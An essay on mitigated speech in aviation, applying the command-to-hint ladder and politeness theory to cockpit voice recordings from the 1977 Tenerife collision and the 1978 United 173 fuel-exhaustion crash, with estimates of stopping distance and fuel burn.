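# Mitigated speech and cockpit hierarchy: how doubtful warnings go unheard, in aircraft and in AI companies

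## Rank in the cockpit and the language of indirect warnings

Mitigated speech is wording that softens a statement or request, often towards someone of higher rank. Suppose an airliner is circling near its destination and the first officer (the second pilot) notices that little fuel remains. The first officer could tell the captain, "Land now," ask, "Do you want to start the approach?" or remark that the gauges are getting low. The captain might answer that remark with "Yes, they are," and go on circling. The danger is the same each time, but softer wording leaves the captain more to work out alone, and the remark about the gauges leaves nearly everything.

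Interest in mitigated speech grew out of air accidents in which a crew member had noticed something wrong and mentioned it to no effect. Anyone junior who has to warn someone senior about a danger that may not exist is in much the same position, and the staff of companies that build AI models are a recent example.

### Three jobs and a tape recorder

A large airliner of the 1970s usually had three people in its cockpit. The captain commanded the aircraft, the first officer was the second pilot, and the flight engineer sat behind them at a panel of gauges and switches, watching the fuel, engines and other systems. In *Group Interaction in the Cockpit*, Krifka, Martens and Schwarz describe an experienced captain with status and legal power, a first officer with typically less experience and lower status, and a flight engineer with even fewer rights.

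Rank does not determine who flies the plane. Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, and whoever is not flying monitors the one who is. So when the captain flies, the first officer's job includes catching the captain's mistakes, however awkward that may be.

Final authority stays with the captain throughout. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, call an action proposed by anyone else a "draft order", which becomes a real order when the captain ratifies it, aloud or tacitly. The captain can also make the whole crew attend to a threat, while the others can only suggest that it deserves attention. A 
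warning from a subordinate therefore leads to action only if the captain first takes up the topic and then agrees to do something about it.

Much of the evidence about such conversations comes from the cockpit voice recorder, a crash-resistant device that tapes cockpit sounds. The recorders of the period kept only about the last thirty minutes. Investigators transcribe the tape and label the voices. In the transcripts that Goguen and his co-authors used, "CAM" means that the cockpit-area microphone picked up the voice. "CAM-1" is the captain, "CAM-3" is the flight engineer, and "CAM-?" is an unidentified voice.

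A tape of this kind is good evidence of how people phrased things but poor evidence of what they thought. It doesn't capture someone pointing at a gauge or a worry they keep to themselves, so when a crew member is silent, the transcript alone doesn't show whether they had seen the danger.

### What counts as softening

Goguen and colleagues illustrate mitigation with requests to close a window. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is more so. Adding "damn" and "right now" makes the order what they call aggravated. In English, questions are softer than imperatives, "might" and "could" are softer than plain verbs, and a tag such as "OK?" or "right?" softens what comes before it by asking for agreement.

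These are all properties of the words, and Goguen and his co-authors warn against reading a speaker's state of mind directly from them. A first officer who says "I think we may be getting low on fuel" could be certain but polite, or could really be unsure, and the captain has only the sentence to go on.

The best-known classification of such sentences has six steps, from command down to hint, and is credited to Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA's Ames Research Center. They presented it in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999) at an astronautical congress in Amsterdam, with mixed crews on long space missions in mind. They had asked airline pilots to write down, word for word, what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake, and then sorted the answers. In one of their incidents, the other pilot was flying on towards a storm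 that showed on the weather radar. Their example of a command was "Turn 30° right", and their example of a hint was "That return at 25 miles looks mean."

The same six steps work for a fuel warning:

| Step | Fuel warning | What the speaker leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn towards the runway and land." | Almost nothing |
| Crew obligation statement | "We need to land now." | Who is to act |
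| Crew suggestion | "Let's start the approach." | Who is to act, and whether the crew has to |
| Query | "When would you like to start the approach?" | Whether the captain is willing |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to land soon." | Whether this is a request at all |
| Hint | "That fuel gauge looks low." | What to do, and whether anything needs doing |

According to *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer's final report to NASA, a command demands compliance, while an obligation statement appeals to a duty the crew already has. A suggestion only proposes an action. A pilot who uses a query asks whether the other pilot is willing to act, and one who states a preference makes no overt request. A hint only points to a problem or reminds the other pilot of a goal they had already agreed on.

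The ladder is less regular than a table suggests. Lower steps generally name the action less plainly and press for it less hard, but the two don't always decrease together. For example, "I think it would be wise to land soon" arguably presses harder than the query one step above it. Listeners may also be unable to distinguish all six steps. Goguen and his co-authors found that native speakers could reliably tell apart only four degrees, one of them aggravated.

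Hints in particular vary in how clearly they convey a problem. An earlier paper that Fischer included with her report separates strong hints ("We were assigned 9000 ft") from mild ones, such as asking whether anyone is on the approach to the parallel runway. A pilot flying at another altitude who hears the strong hint knows at once what to do, but a pilot who hears the question may simply answer it.

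Stating a fact weakens a warning when the listener has to infer the command from it. One pilot in the study wrote both: "We are too far left of centerline for parallel approaches - correct right immediately!" Fischer and Orasanu also put two categories outside the ladder, for actions that the speaker would carry out personally. The speaker either commits to the action, as in "I'm going to tell the tower about our fuel", or leaves the decision to the captain, as in "Do you want me to tell the tower about our fuel?"

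Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) popularized the ladder and the phrase "mitigated speech". The original papers may confuse readers, because Fischer and Orasanu mostly write of strategies to "mitigate" pilot error. They mean correcting the error, which is nearly the opposite of softening a warning about it.

### How a statement of fact can serve as a request

Someone who hints is attempting what philosophers of language call an indirect speech act, which is one act performed by way of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of telling someone that he is standing on your foot. You are describing where he is standing, but normally you are also demanding that he move.

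An indirect request succeeds only if the hearer has a fair chance of recognising your intention. You cannot ask for the salt by praising the weather, even if you mean to. The hearer works out the request by looking for the best explanation of why you spoke. There is really only one explanation for telling someone they are standing on your foot, but there may be several for mentioning fuel. Reading out quantities is part of a flight engineer's ordinary work, so when a captain hears a fuel figure, the most natural explanation is often that a routine reading was due.

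Even analysts with a transcript and plenty of time struggle to tell whether a remark is a request. When Krifka and colleagues classified what crews said in flight simulators, they counted remarks like "It is cold in here" as reports, because nobody could be sure that the speaker meant them as requests. The philosopher Rod Bertolet, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that indirect speech acts exist at all. In his view, the remark is just a clue to what the speaker hopes or wants. A captain who took that view of "that fuel gauge looks low" would learn that the first officer was worried, but could ignore the remark without refusing a request.

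Captains also speak indirectly, usually with little harm. In the recording of United 173, which crashed at Portland in 1978, the captain says, "What I need is the wind, really." Goguen and colleagues read this as an order to report the wind. In the theory they use, giving an order requires authority over the person addressed. A captain has that authority, so the crew can easily take a captain's stated wish as an instruction. A first officer has no such authority over the captain, who may therefore not recognize a stated wish as a request to act.

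### The price of correcting a captain

Why would anyone hint when the stakes are this high? The standard account comes from the linguists Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*. They start from "face", the public self-image that people want to keep up. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, sets out its two sides: positive face is the want to be approved of, and negative face is the want to be free of interference. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other, and the greater the threat, the more care a speaker takes. Brown and Levinson write the weight of the threat as a sum:

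W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer. P is the hearer's power over the speaker. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, quotes their definition of P as how far the hearer can impose his own plans and self-image at the speaker's expense. R is the size of the imposition. Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* illustrates R with requests to borrow things. Asking for a pen for a minute takes little politeness, asking for a book for a week takes more, and asking for a car takes a lot more, even for a short trip.

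Invented values from 1 to 5 for D, P and R show how rank affects W. A first officer and a captain who get on reasonably well might have D = 2. Correcting the captain's flying is a large imposition, say R = 4, because it threatens both kinds of face by implying that the captain has made a mistake and asking the captain to drop a plan. The captain's power over the first officer is P = 5, so W = 11. If the captain corrects the first officer for the same error, D is unchanged because distance is the same in both directions, and R can stay at 4, but P drops to 1 and W falls to 7. On these numbers, the captain's correction is less risky than the first officer asking to borrow the captain's pen, which has R = 1 and so W = 2 + 5 + 1 = 8.

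As W rises, Brown and Levinson expect speakers to move from plain speech to speech that stresses solidarity ("let's") or deference ("would you mind"), then to hinting, and finally to not performing the act at all. Silence is therefore at the far end of the same scale as softened speech.

A first officer who is unsure has an extra reason to hint. If the fuel turns out to be fine, a first officer who only mentioned the gauge hasn't accused anyone. Brown and Levinson allow for emergencies, in which people can shout "Watch out!" without giving offence, but that exception depends on both people seeing the emergency. A first officer with a doubtful warning can't be sure there is one, and a captain who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason yet to excuse a blunt tone.

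Junior crew members have a reason to soften their warnings beyond timidity. Fischer and Orasanu point out that a superior may take a command from a subordinate as a threat and refuse to comply. A junior crew member therefore has to make the warning clear while keeping the captain willing to act.

The formula is only a rough guide. Spencer-Oatey found that researchers had used "distance" for at least six different things, including social similarity, how long two people have known each other, and whether they like each other. Two pilots share a profession but may well have first met that morning, so D could be low or high depending on the meaning chosen. Power was a fairly unified dimension in her review, so this ambiguity matters less in the example above, which depends mostly on power.

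Fischer and Orasanu found no general tendency for pilots to be more indirect about highly embarrassing errors than about small oversights, although politeness theory predicts one. They think the most likely explanation is that an embarrassing error is also a big one, and some pilots focused on the embarrassment while others focused on the size of the mistake. American first officers did become more indirect about embarrassing errors when the flight was at high risk.

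### Silence, softening and failed listening

These accidents, often all described as failures to "speak up", involve different problems that need separating. A crew member may see a danger and stay silent, or mention it so softly that the captain misses the danger or the request. A crew member may also say plainly what is wrong and what to do, and the captain may still not act. A crew member who never noticed the danger is a separate case, because they had nothing to report.

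Official statistics tend not to distinguish pilots who overlooked a problem from pilots who saw it but could not get it across. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew had played a part. According to Fischer, it found errors of "monitoring or challenging" in three quarters of them, a category that includes both kinds of failure.

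In her account, softened speech can fail in two ways. The listener may take the words at face value and miss the request, as when a captain answers "yes, they are" to a remark about the gauges. Or the listener may catch the request but mistake politeness for indecision, as when a captain thinks "if it were serious, he'd have said so."

On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington with snow and ice on it and a frozen indicator that gave a false reading of engine power. It crashed into the Potomac River. Before takeoff, the first officer had hinted at the danger from ice, but the captain did not act on the hints. While they waited for clearance, the first officer remarked on the icicles hanging from another aircraft, and the captain said, "Yeah." Later the first officer said, "Let's check those tops again since we've been sitting here awhile." The captain answered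 that they would be going in a minute.

During the take-off run, the first officer looked at the engine readings and said, "That's not right." The captain said it was. "Naw, I don't think that's right," the first officer replied, but seven seconds later he said, "Ah, maybe it is."

Fischer and Orasanu offer indirect speech as a possible reason for the first officer's failure. That seems correct for his remark about the icicles, but it explains his other warnings less well. On their own scale of directness, "Let's check those tops again" is a crew suggestion, three steps above a hint. It names an action and gives a reason, and the captain let it drop, which looks more like a failure to listen. "That's not right" states the problem bluntly but doesn't tell the captain to stop the take-off. The captain heard it and disagreed, and the first officer then partly retracted the warning.

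Classifying the failure matters because different failures need different remedies. Training in plain speaking might have helped with the remark about the icicles, but it does nothing about a captain who hears a clear proposal and ignores it. That captain needs separate training. Since the type of failure can change from one sentence to the next, investigators have to classify the recording line by line, for Tenerife, United 173 and Avianca 52 as well as Air Florida.

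## Tenerife, 1977: a flight engineer's question during the take-off run

On 27 March 1977 a bomb exploded in the passenger terminal at Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, and the threat of a second one closed the airport. Several airliners diverted to Los Rodeos, on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Two were Boeing 747s: KLM 4805, a charter flight from Amsterdam, and Pan Am 1736, from Los Angeles via New York. That afternoon they collided on the Los Rodeos runway, killing 583 people, including everyone on the KLM aircraft. It remains the deadliest accident in aviation history, according to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

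Diverted aircraft had filled the parking area and blocked the taxiway, so both 747s had to taxi along the runway. KLM went first, to the far end, and turned around. Pan Am followed, with instructions to leave by the third exit. That exit needed two very sharp turns, and the crew went past it towards the fourth. Meanwhile, low cloud was drifting across the airport. The full Spanish accident report, CIAIAC's *Accidente ocurrido el 27 de marzo de 1977*, gives runway visibility as 3 kilometres at 16:36 and 300 metres at 17:02. The two crews couldn't see each other, and the controllers couldn't see either aircraft.

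The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was also short of time. Since December 1976 Dutch law had set rigid limits on a crew's working hours, and a captain who exceeded them risked prosecution. The new rules were too complicated to work out in the cockpit, so he radioed the company in Amsterdam. Staff there told him there would probably be no problem if he took off before a certain hour.

The captain was KLM's chief flying instructor. The first officer, Klaas Meurs, had 9,200 flying hours but only 95 on the 747, and the captain had certified him to fly it. The flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, had 17,031 hours, more than the captain's 11,700.

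### The last minute

The crew needed an air traffic control (ATC) clearance, which gave the route to fly after departure, and a separate clearance to take off. At 41 seconds past 5:05 p.m., they had neither. The captain opened the throttles slightly, and the first officer said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain replied, "No, I know that, go ahead, ask." These quotations come from the English translation printed in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979).

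The first officer radioed that KLM was ready for take-off and waiting for its ATC clearance. At 1705:53 the controller began reading out the route, which included the words "right turn after takeoff". The captain said "Yes" just before the controller finished. At 1706:09 the first officer began reading the route back, as procedure required. Less than two seconds later the captain released the brakes, and at 1706:12 he said, "Let's go, check thrust." The first officer was still talking to the tower as the aircraft started to roll, and he ended with "We are now at takeoff."

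The controller understood this to mean that KLM was waiting at the take-off position. When Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first played the tower's tape together, hardly any of them realised that the co-pilot meant the aircraft was taking off.

At 1706:18 the controller answered "OK", paused for almost two seconds, then said, "Stand by for takeoff, I will call you." The Pan Am crew, uneasy at what they heard, radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions overlapped, causing a squeal of about three seconds in the KLM cockpit. Either message should have stopped the take-off if it had been heard clearly. The Spanish investigators judged that the controller's words were distorted but still intelligible.

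The KLM crew then had another chance to learn that Pan Am was still on the runway. At 1706:25 the controller asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear, and Pan Am answered, "OK, will report when we're clear." Both calls were audible in the KLM cockpit. At 1706:32 the flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain said, "What do you say?" At 1706:34 the engineer asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered emphatically, "Oh, yes."

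Neither of the others raised it again. At 1706:43 the first officer called V1, the speed beyond which a crew is normally committed to taking off. The captain cried out about four seconds later. The KLM aircraft had just left the ground when its main landing gear hit the Pan Am at 1706:49, about 13 seconds after the captain's "yes".

### A question that one word could close

The flight engineer had correctly noticed the danger, but he only asked about another aircraft's position. He didn't mention stopping, waiting or calling the tower, so his question is a hint rather than a query on Fischer and Orasanu's ladder.

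The engineer's question also left out his evidence. He had apparently just heard the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were clear of the runway, which implied that they weren't clear yet. If the captain had missed that call, he learned from the question only that his engineer was wondering about the Pan Am.

An attentive listener could have heard doubt in the question, because people say "Is he not clear, then?" when they have just heard something that suggests he isn't. But a yes-or-no question also invites the other person to settle the matter, and this captain apparently already believed that the runway was empty. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998), in *Human Factors*, print the exchange in Dutch. In English, "yes" can be unclear as a reply to a negative question, but the captain said *jawel*, which Dutch speakers use to contradict a negative, so he could only have meant that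 the Pan Am was off the runway.

The FAA partly blames the engineer for not insisting that the captain listen to him. That seems harsh, since he repeated the question and named the aircraft the second time. The captain heard him and answered confidently without any basis, because Pan Am had never reported the runway clear. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), which gives the official conclusions of Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists four errors by the captain that together make up the "fundamental cause". He took off without clearance, didn't obey the instruction to stand by, didn't stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and answered the engineer's question with an emphatic "yes".

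Fifty-one seconds before the engineer spoke, the first officer had corrected the same captain, who conceded the point at once. "Wait a minute" is a command, and the rest of the sentence gave a reason that the captain could hardly dispute. The first officer's wording was blunter than the engineer's, but that alone may not explain the different outcomes, because the two situations differed in other ways. The first officer was certain, the aircraft was standing still, and asking for the clearance took a few seconds. The engineer had a doubtful warning, and acting on it meant abandoning a take-off at speed, with the duty limit approaching.

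It isn't clear how much the first officer's correction achieved. The usual reading is that the captain was trying to take off at 1705:41 and the first officer stopped him. The Dutch authorities disagreed. In a passage quoted in the pilots' forum thread *747-200 cockpit checklist and takeoff proceedures?*, they describe the throttle movement as a standard application of engine power with the brakes held. The flight recorder data are consistent with this, because they show the take-off roll beginning only at 1706:11. On the Dutch reading, the first officer reminded the captain of a missing step but did not prevent a take-off.

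The first officer had also named only the ATC clearance. The crew had that once the controller read out the route, but nobody in the cockpit had mentioned that they still needed take-off clearance. When the aircraft began to roll, he didn't say "wait" again. *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*, on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, treats "We are now at takeoff" as his last attempt to respond to the captain's error. If so, he addressed the controller, who misunderstood him, instead of the captain, who could have stopped the take-off.

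### Why nobody objected again

The Spanish investigators wrote that the first officer and the engineer made no further objections, "perhaps" because the captain's prestige made it hard to imagine him making such a large error. Elsewhere they suggest that a first officer who was new to the 747 and flying with the captain who had certified him might not ask questions when in doubt, because he would assume that the captain was always right.

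Politeness theory describes a junior who stays worried but keeps quiet for fear of giving offence. Trust in the captain's expertise would work differently, because the junior may hear "Oh, yes" and stop worrying. The recording can't show which of these happened, if either did. The investigators found nothing abnormal on it about authority in the cockpit, and none of the three men survived to be asked. An explanation based on prestige also has to account for the first officer's blunt correction less than a minute earlier. One guess is that correcting a chief instructor once is easier than correcting him twice.

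McCreary and colleagues go further than the evidence allows. Drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, they suggest that stress made the crew fall back into overly subordinate behaviour. They also cite a linguistic analysis in which the first officer softened his requests, for example by phrasing statements as questions. But in the last minute, at least, his correction was blunt and the engineer asked the questions. They also say the first officer was on his first flight as a co-pilot, which cannot be right because he had 95 hours on the 747.

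The Dutch authorities gave their view in a report by the Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) and in a shorter reply to Spain, available as Project Tenerife's *Dutch Comments on the Spanish Report Dated October 1978* (2009). They accepted that the captain had taken off too early, but they gave much more weight to a mutual misunderstanding between the crew and the controller. Several facts support this view. The route clearance contained the word "takeoff", the captain said "Yes" on hearing it, and the controller's first response to "We are now at takeoff" was "OK". NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript from the American television series, also concludes that the captain apparently misunderstood which kind of clearance he had. The Spanish investigators, too, counted the inadequate language as a contributing factor, and they recommended keeping the word "take-off" out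 of route clearances.

If the whole crew thought they had permission to take off, the first officer had no reason to object when the aircraft started moving, so rank isn't needed to explain his silence. The misunderstanding explains less about the flight engineer, who had noticed a separate problem. Another aircraft might still be on the runway, which would make take-off unsafe even with a valid clearance.

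American investigators could not issue their own report because the accident had happened on Spanish territory. *KLM Pan Am Disaster*, from The Airline Pilots Forum and Resource, recounts that the US pilots' union therefore took on the job with human factors specialists. The resulting Air Line Pilots Association study, *Aircraft Accident Report*, praised Spain for examining human factors at all, but drew attention to workload. In a passage quoted in the Vietnamese encyclopedia article *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, the study group notes that both pilots faced heavy demands on their attention as visibility worsened, while the engineer had less to do. That would explain why only he reacted to Pan Am's reply.

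The union's group also thought the engineer probably hadn't taken in the controller's request just before it. The controller had earlier called the Pan Am aircraft "Clipper", but this time he said "Papa Alpha". If the group was right, the engineer's evidence may have been one short sentence overheard on the radio, and his uncertainty was reasonable.

These accounts can all be partly true. Workload may explain why the pilots missed the call, and misunderstanding may explain why they began the take-off. Only the prestige account implies that someone may have held back a doubt. Airlines later took up that account in crew training, although it has the least direct evidence.

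### Would "stop" have been in time?

The first officer called V1 eleven seconds after the engineer's first question, so the crew could still have abandoned the take-off when the engineer spoke. But V1 only indicates whether an aircraft can stop before the end of the runway, which was 3,400 metres long. The Pan Am wreckage lay only about 1,385 metres from the start, so the V1 call doesn't show whether the crew could have stopped in time to avoid the collision.

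A rough estimate is possible from the timings. The recorder shows the aircraft beginning to move 37.33 seconds before impact. If it covered 1,385 metres in that time at a steady acceleration *a*, then

1,385 = ½ × *a* × 37.33²

which gives *a* ≈ 2 metres per second squared. Speed at any moment is then *a* multiplied by the time since the start. The last column of the table assumes that the captain takes two seconds to react, while the aircraft keeps accelerating, and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

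| Moment | Estimated speed | Distance left to the Pan Am | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's first question, 1706:32 | 150 km/h | 960 m | 500 m |
| Captain's "Oh, yes", 1706:35 | 170 km/h | 810 m | 630 m |
| V1 call, 1706:43 | 230 km/h | 380 m | 1,030 m |

So a "stop" at 1706:32 would very probably have prevented the collision if the captain had obeyed it. Even if a damp runway had cut the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft would have needed about 770 metres to stop, and it had 960. The question and answer used up roughly 150 metres of runway, and with braking that poor, a "stop" at the moment of the captain's "yes" would have come too late.

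The estimate assumes steady acceleration, but the engines reached take-off power only at 1706:19. The aircraft had therefore probably covered less ground by 1706:32 than estimated, which would have left more room to stop. Some retellings make the decision look easier than it was. In IHI's *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, a video for health workers, the engineer speaks up at 35 or 40 knots, whereas the timings suggest about 80 knots (150 km/h).

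The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the captain would have obeyed. A captain who was sure that the runway was clear might have answered "stop" with the same "What do you say?" and kept going. The engineer would also have had to call off a take-off because of one overheard sentence. He did have an option between a question and an order. He could have said "Pan Am is still on the runway", which is no longer than the question he asked and would have given the captain a fact to check.

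## United 173, 1978: fuel figures reported without a conclusion

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 from Denver with 189 people on board, ran out of fuel after circling near Portland, Oregon, for an hour. It crashed in a wooded suburb about six nautical miles from the airport, killing eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant. Unlike the KLM crew at Tenerife, who had only seconds to act on the engineer's question, this crew had most of an hour and mentioned fuel repeatedly.

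When the first officer, who was flying, asked for the landing gear, it came down with a loud thump and the aircraft swung to the right. Only the nose gear's green light came on. The accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), available as AVweb's *Close-Up*, traces the fault to corrosion in a cylinder that normally slows the right main gear as it extends. The cylinder's rod pulled apart, so the gear fell freely and disabled the switch that controlled its cockpit light, although the wheels were down and locked.

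At 1712 the captain told the approach controller that he had a gear problem and would stay at 5,000 feet. The flight engineer checked the indicators that rise from the top of the wings when the main gear is locked, and they showed it was down. With that indication, United's manual allowed the captain to land at his discretion. He also consulted United's maintenance staff in San Francisco, who confirmed that the crew had done everything possible.

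By about 1744 the crew had done all they could about the gear. The captain agreed with San Francisco that he would land at about 1805, once the flight attendants had prepared the passengers for a possible evacuation. "I'm not gonna hurry the girls," he said. The flight manual required him to tell the attendants how much time they had, but he didn't.

### An hour of fuel

The aircraft had about 13,334 lb of fuel when the delay began. With the gear down and the flaps partly extended, it burned about 220 lb a minute:

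13,334 ÷ 220 ≈ 61 minutes

The tanks would therefore be empty at about 1813. The first engine failed at about 1807 and the last at about 1813, and the aircraft hit the ground at about 1815.

At 1750 the captain asked the engineer for a landing data card, which depends on the aircraft's expected weight. "Figure about another fifteen minutes," he said, and "give us three or four thousand pounds on top of zero fuel weight". Zero fuel weight is the weight of the loaded aircraft without fuel, so he was expecting to land with 3,000 or 4,000 lb in the tanks. They then held about 5,000 lb:

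5,000 − (15 × 220) = 1,700 lb

That is less than eight minutes of flying. The crew would have had to land by about 1755 to have 4,000 lb of fuel left.

Drag from the lowered landing gear and flaps made the plane burn fuel faster than usual, which may have misled the captain. United allowed 7,800 lb for 45 minutes of circling at that height with gear and flaps up, or about 173 lb a minute. Even at that lower rate, 15 minutes would have left only 2,400 lb.

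### What the crew said about fuel

The table gives the main remarks about fuel in the cockpit, with the wording from the NTSB's transcript. "Frostie" was the flight engineer. Most of the fuel quantities in the last column come from the FAA's *Reported Fuel Time Line* (2022), which compares the crew's figures with calculated ones. The rest are calculated from the same burn rate.

| Time | Remark | Captain's reply | What the remark gave | Calculated fuel |
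|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1746:52 | First officer: "How much fuel we got, Frostie?" Engineer: "Five thousand." | None | A number | 5,700 lb |
| 1748:54 | First officer, to the captain: "What's the fuel show now, buddy?" | "Five." | A question, which drew a number | 5,300 lb |
| 1749:00 | Engineer: a partly unintelligible remark about the fuel pump lights | "That's about right, the feed pumps are starting to blink." | A sign that about 5,000 lb remained | 5,300 lb |
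| 1750:34 | Engineer: "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." | "Right", from an unidentified voice | A consequence | 4,900 lb |
| 1756:53 | First officer: "How much fuel you got now?" Engineer: four thousand, a thousand in each tank | None | A number | 3,500 lb |
| 1802:22 | Engineer: "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." | "Okay", then instructions for the touchdown | A number | 2,300 lb |
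| 1806:46 | First officer: "We're going to lose an engine, buddy." | "Why?" | A consequence | 1,400 lb |
| 1808:45 | First officer: "Get this … on the ground." | None; 36 seconds later he told the controller he was coming in | An action | 900 lb |

Until the first engine began to fail, only the remark at 1750 mentioned a consequence. Neither the first officer nor the engineer gave a deadline or proposed an action.

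The 1750 remark came closest to a warning because it plainly contradicted the captain's plan. But "low" could mean 3,000 lb or 300, and the engineer didn't say what the captain should do instead, so the remark is still a hint on Fischer and Orasanu's ladder. Just before the remark, someone had questioned the plan by asking, "Fifteen minutes?" The NTSB attributes that question to the first officer, while Goguen and colleagues attribute it to the engineer. If the NTSB is right, both of the captain's subordinates had doubts about the extra 15 minutes.

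Thirteen seconds after saying there wasn't enough fuel, the engineer dropped his objection and read out the figures for the landing card: "Take three thousand pounds, two hundred and four." The first figure was the lower of the captain's two fuel estimates, and the second was the landing weight, 204,000 lb.

Within another minute the captain told the engineer to inform United's staff in Portland that they would land with about 4,000 lb. The engineer did so, and in the same call gave the current fuel as about 5,000 lb and confirmed a landing at about 1805. Those figures allowed 1,000 lb for roughly 12 minutes of flying, which would use about 2,600 lb.

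At 1756 the engineer answered the first officer's question about fuel, and half a minute later the captain sent him to check on the cabin preparations. The captain said he didn't want to hurry the attendants but would like to land in another ten minutes or so. That meant landing at about 1807, later than the time he had agreed with the company. The engineer was away from his gauges for about four minutes.

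When the engineer came back, he reported "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain said "Okay" and told him what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on touchdown. The captain had heard the number, because a minute later, when the approach controller asked about fuel, he answered "about four thousand, well, make it three thousand". But the report had not changed his plan. He had just told the controller that he would need another three, four or five minutes before starting the approach.

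### What a full warning would have added

At 1802 the engineer could have said, "We have three thousand pounds. That's thirteen minutes until the engines stop. We need to turn back and land now."

This version keeps his number and adds what it meant, how long they had and what to do. The only extra work is dividing 3,000 by 220. Its last sentence is a crew obligation statement, one step below a command, so he wouldn't have had to give the captain an order. The captain could still have disagreed, but only by disputing the thirteen minutes or explaining why he wanted to keep circling.

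United's operations manual already required a crew member who noticed a departure from safe practice to tell the captain at once, so that he "is aware of and understands the particular situation". The captain was aware of the 3,000 lb fuel figure but evidently didn't understand what it meant.

It could still have helped this late, because the crew had a good chance of reaching the runway. The aircraft was about five nautical miles south of the airport and flying away from it, because the first officer had just accepted a turn to the south from the controller. The NTSB considered the accident inevitable from about this point, but that seems too early given its own fuel figures. The tanks held enough for about ten and a half minutes, in which the aircraft could cover some 30 nautical miles at the 170 knots the captain had said he would maintain. The crew would have needed part of that distance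 to line up with the runway, and one engine would probably have failed on the way. By the time the captain decided to go in, at about 1806:40, they were 17 nautical miles away and the first engine was already failing.

### Whether the other two understood the danger

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel properly and to respond properly to the low fuel state and his crew's remarks about it. It said he was preoccupied with the landing gear and preparations for landing. It also found that the other two crew members contributed to the accident because they either had not fully grasped how critical the fuel was or had not managed to convey their concern. It recommended assertiveness training for junior crew members and participative management training for captains.

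The NTSB never decided between the two possibilities, and parts of its report are hard to reconcile. It found that neither man conveyed any concern about running out of fuel until the accident was inevitable. In doing so, it overlooked the engineer's remark at 1750, or at least judged "run us low" too weak to count. Elsewhere the NTSB reasons that if the crew had been aware of the fuel state, somebody would have mentioned the time remaining. But this assumes that crew members who see a danger will say so, which is what is in question.

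The engineer's last remarks suggest that he hadn't understood how soon the fuel would run out. As the engines began to fail, he said there had been "five thousand in there" but "we lost it". At 1810:59 he said that the fuel "sure went to hell all of a sudden", and added, "I told you we had four." But the engines had burned fuel at the same steady rate as before, about 3,100 lb in the 14 minutes since he reported four thousand. The FAA's *United Airlines, Flight 173, N8082U*, a review of the accident's lessons, also concludes that the captain and the engineer were surprised. "I told you" may have been partly self-defence, but it seems more likely that he had been tracking the fuel in pounds rather than in minutes of flight left.

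It is harder to tell how worried the first officer was. He asked about fuel three times in ten minutes, which could have been worry or ordinary monitoring. When the captain asked why they were losing an engine, the first officer answered, "Fuel." But he had accepted the turn away from the airport without comment, and twenty-two seconds after the engineer's "that's it", he calmly told the controller that they intended to land in about five minutes.

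As at Tenerife, the recording can't show what the engineer was thinking. After the captain's "Okay" at 1802, he may have felt reassured, or felt that he had done his duty by reporting the figure. He may also have been reluctant to press a captain who had already passed over his objection. Even his words are uncertain, because the transcript puts "and that's it" in brackets, which NTSB transcribers use for words they are unsure of. Without those words, he was only reporting a fuel reading.

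The engineer died in the crash, so investigators could not ask him what he had thought. The first officer survived, but the NTSB's report relies on the captain's recollections of the flight and cites no interview with the first officer about his own thinking.

Rank may have contributed. The captain had 27,638 flying hours, the first officer 5,209 and the engineer 3,895, and the FAA suggests that this gap made the other two more willing to rely on the captain. If deference kept them quiet, it did so without obvious intimidation. The transcript doesn't show the captain silencing anyone, and the first officer was relaxed enough to call him "buddy".

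### The landing gear and the new gauges

The captain's preoccupation with the landing gear is a strong alternative to any explanation based on his crew's wording, because he might have ignored a blunter warning too. At 1810, with an engine already out and the fuel gauge showing 1,000 lb, he was still asking the engineer to reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on. The FAA compares the crash with that of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in 1972, whose crew were so occupied with a faulty gear light that they let the aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades, killing 101 people.

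But the captain did pay some attention to fuel. He gave the right figure at 1748, noticed the pump lights and corrected himself to the controller at 1803. He didn't convert pounds into minutes of flying time, and neither of his colleagues did it for him. Preoccupation and indirect wording probably made each other worse, because a preoccupied listener will struggle to work out what a bare number means. The NTSB also considered whether he was burning off fuel on purpose, to reduce the risk of fire if the gear collapsed. It found no evidence for this and thought he would have told the others if he had been.

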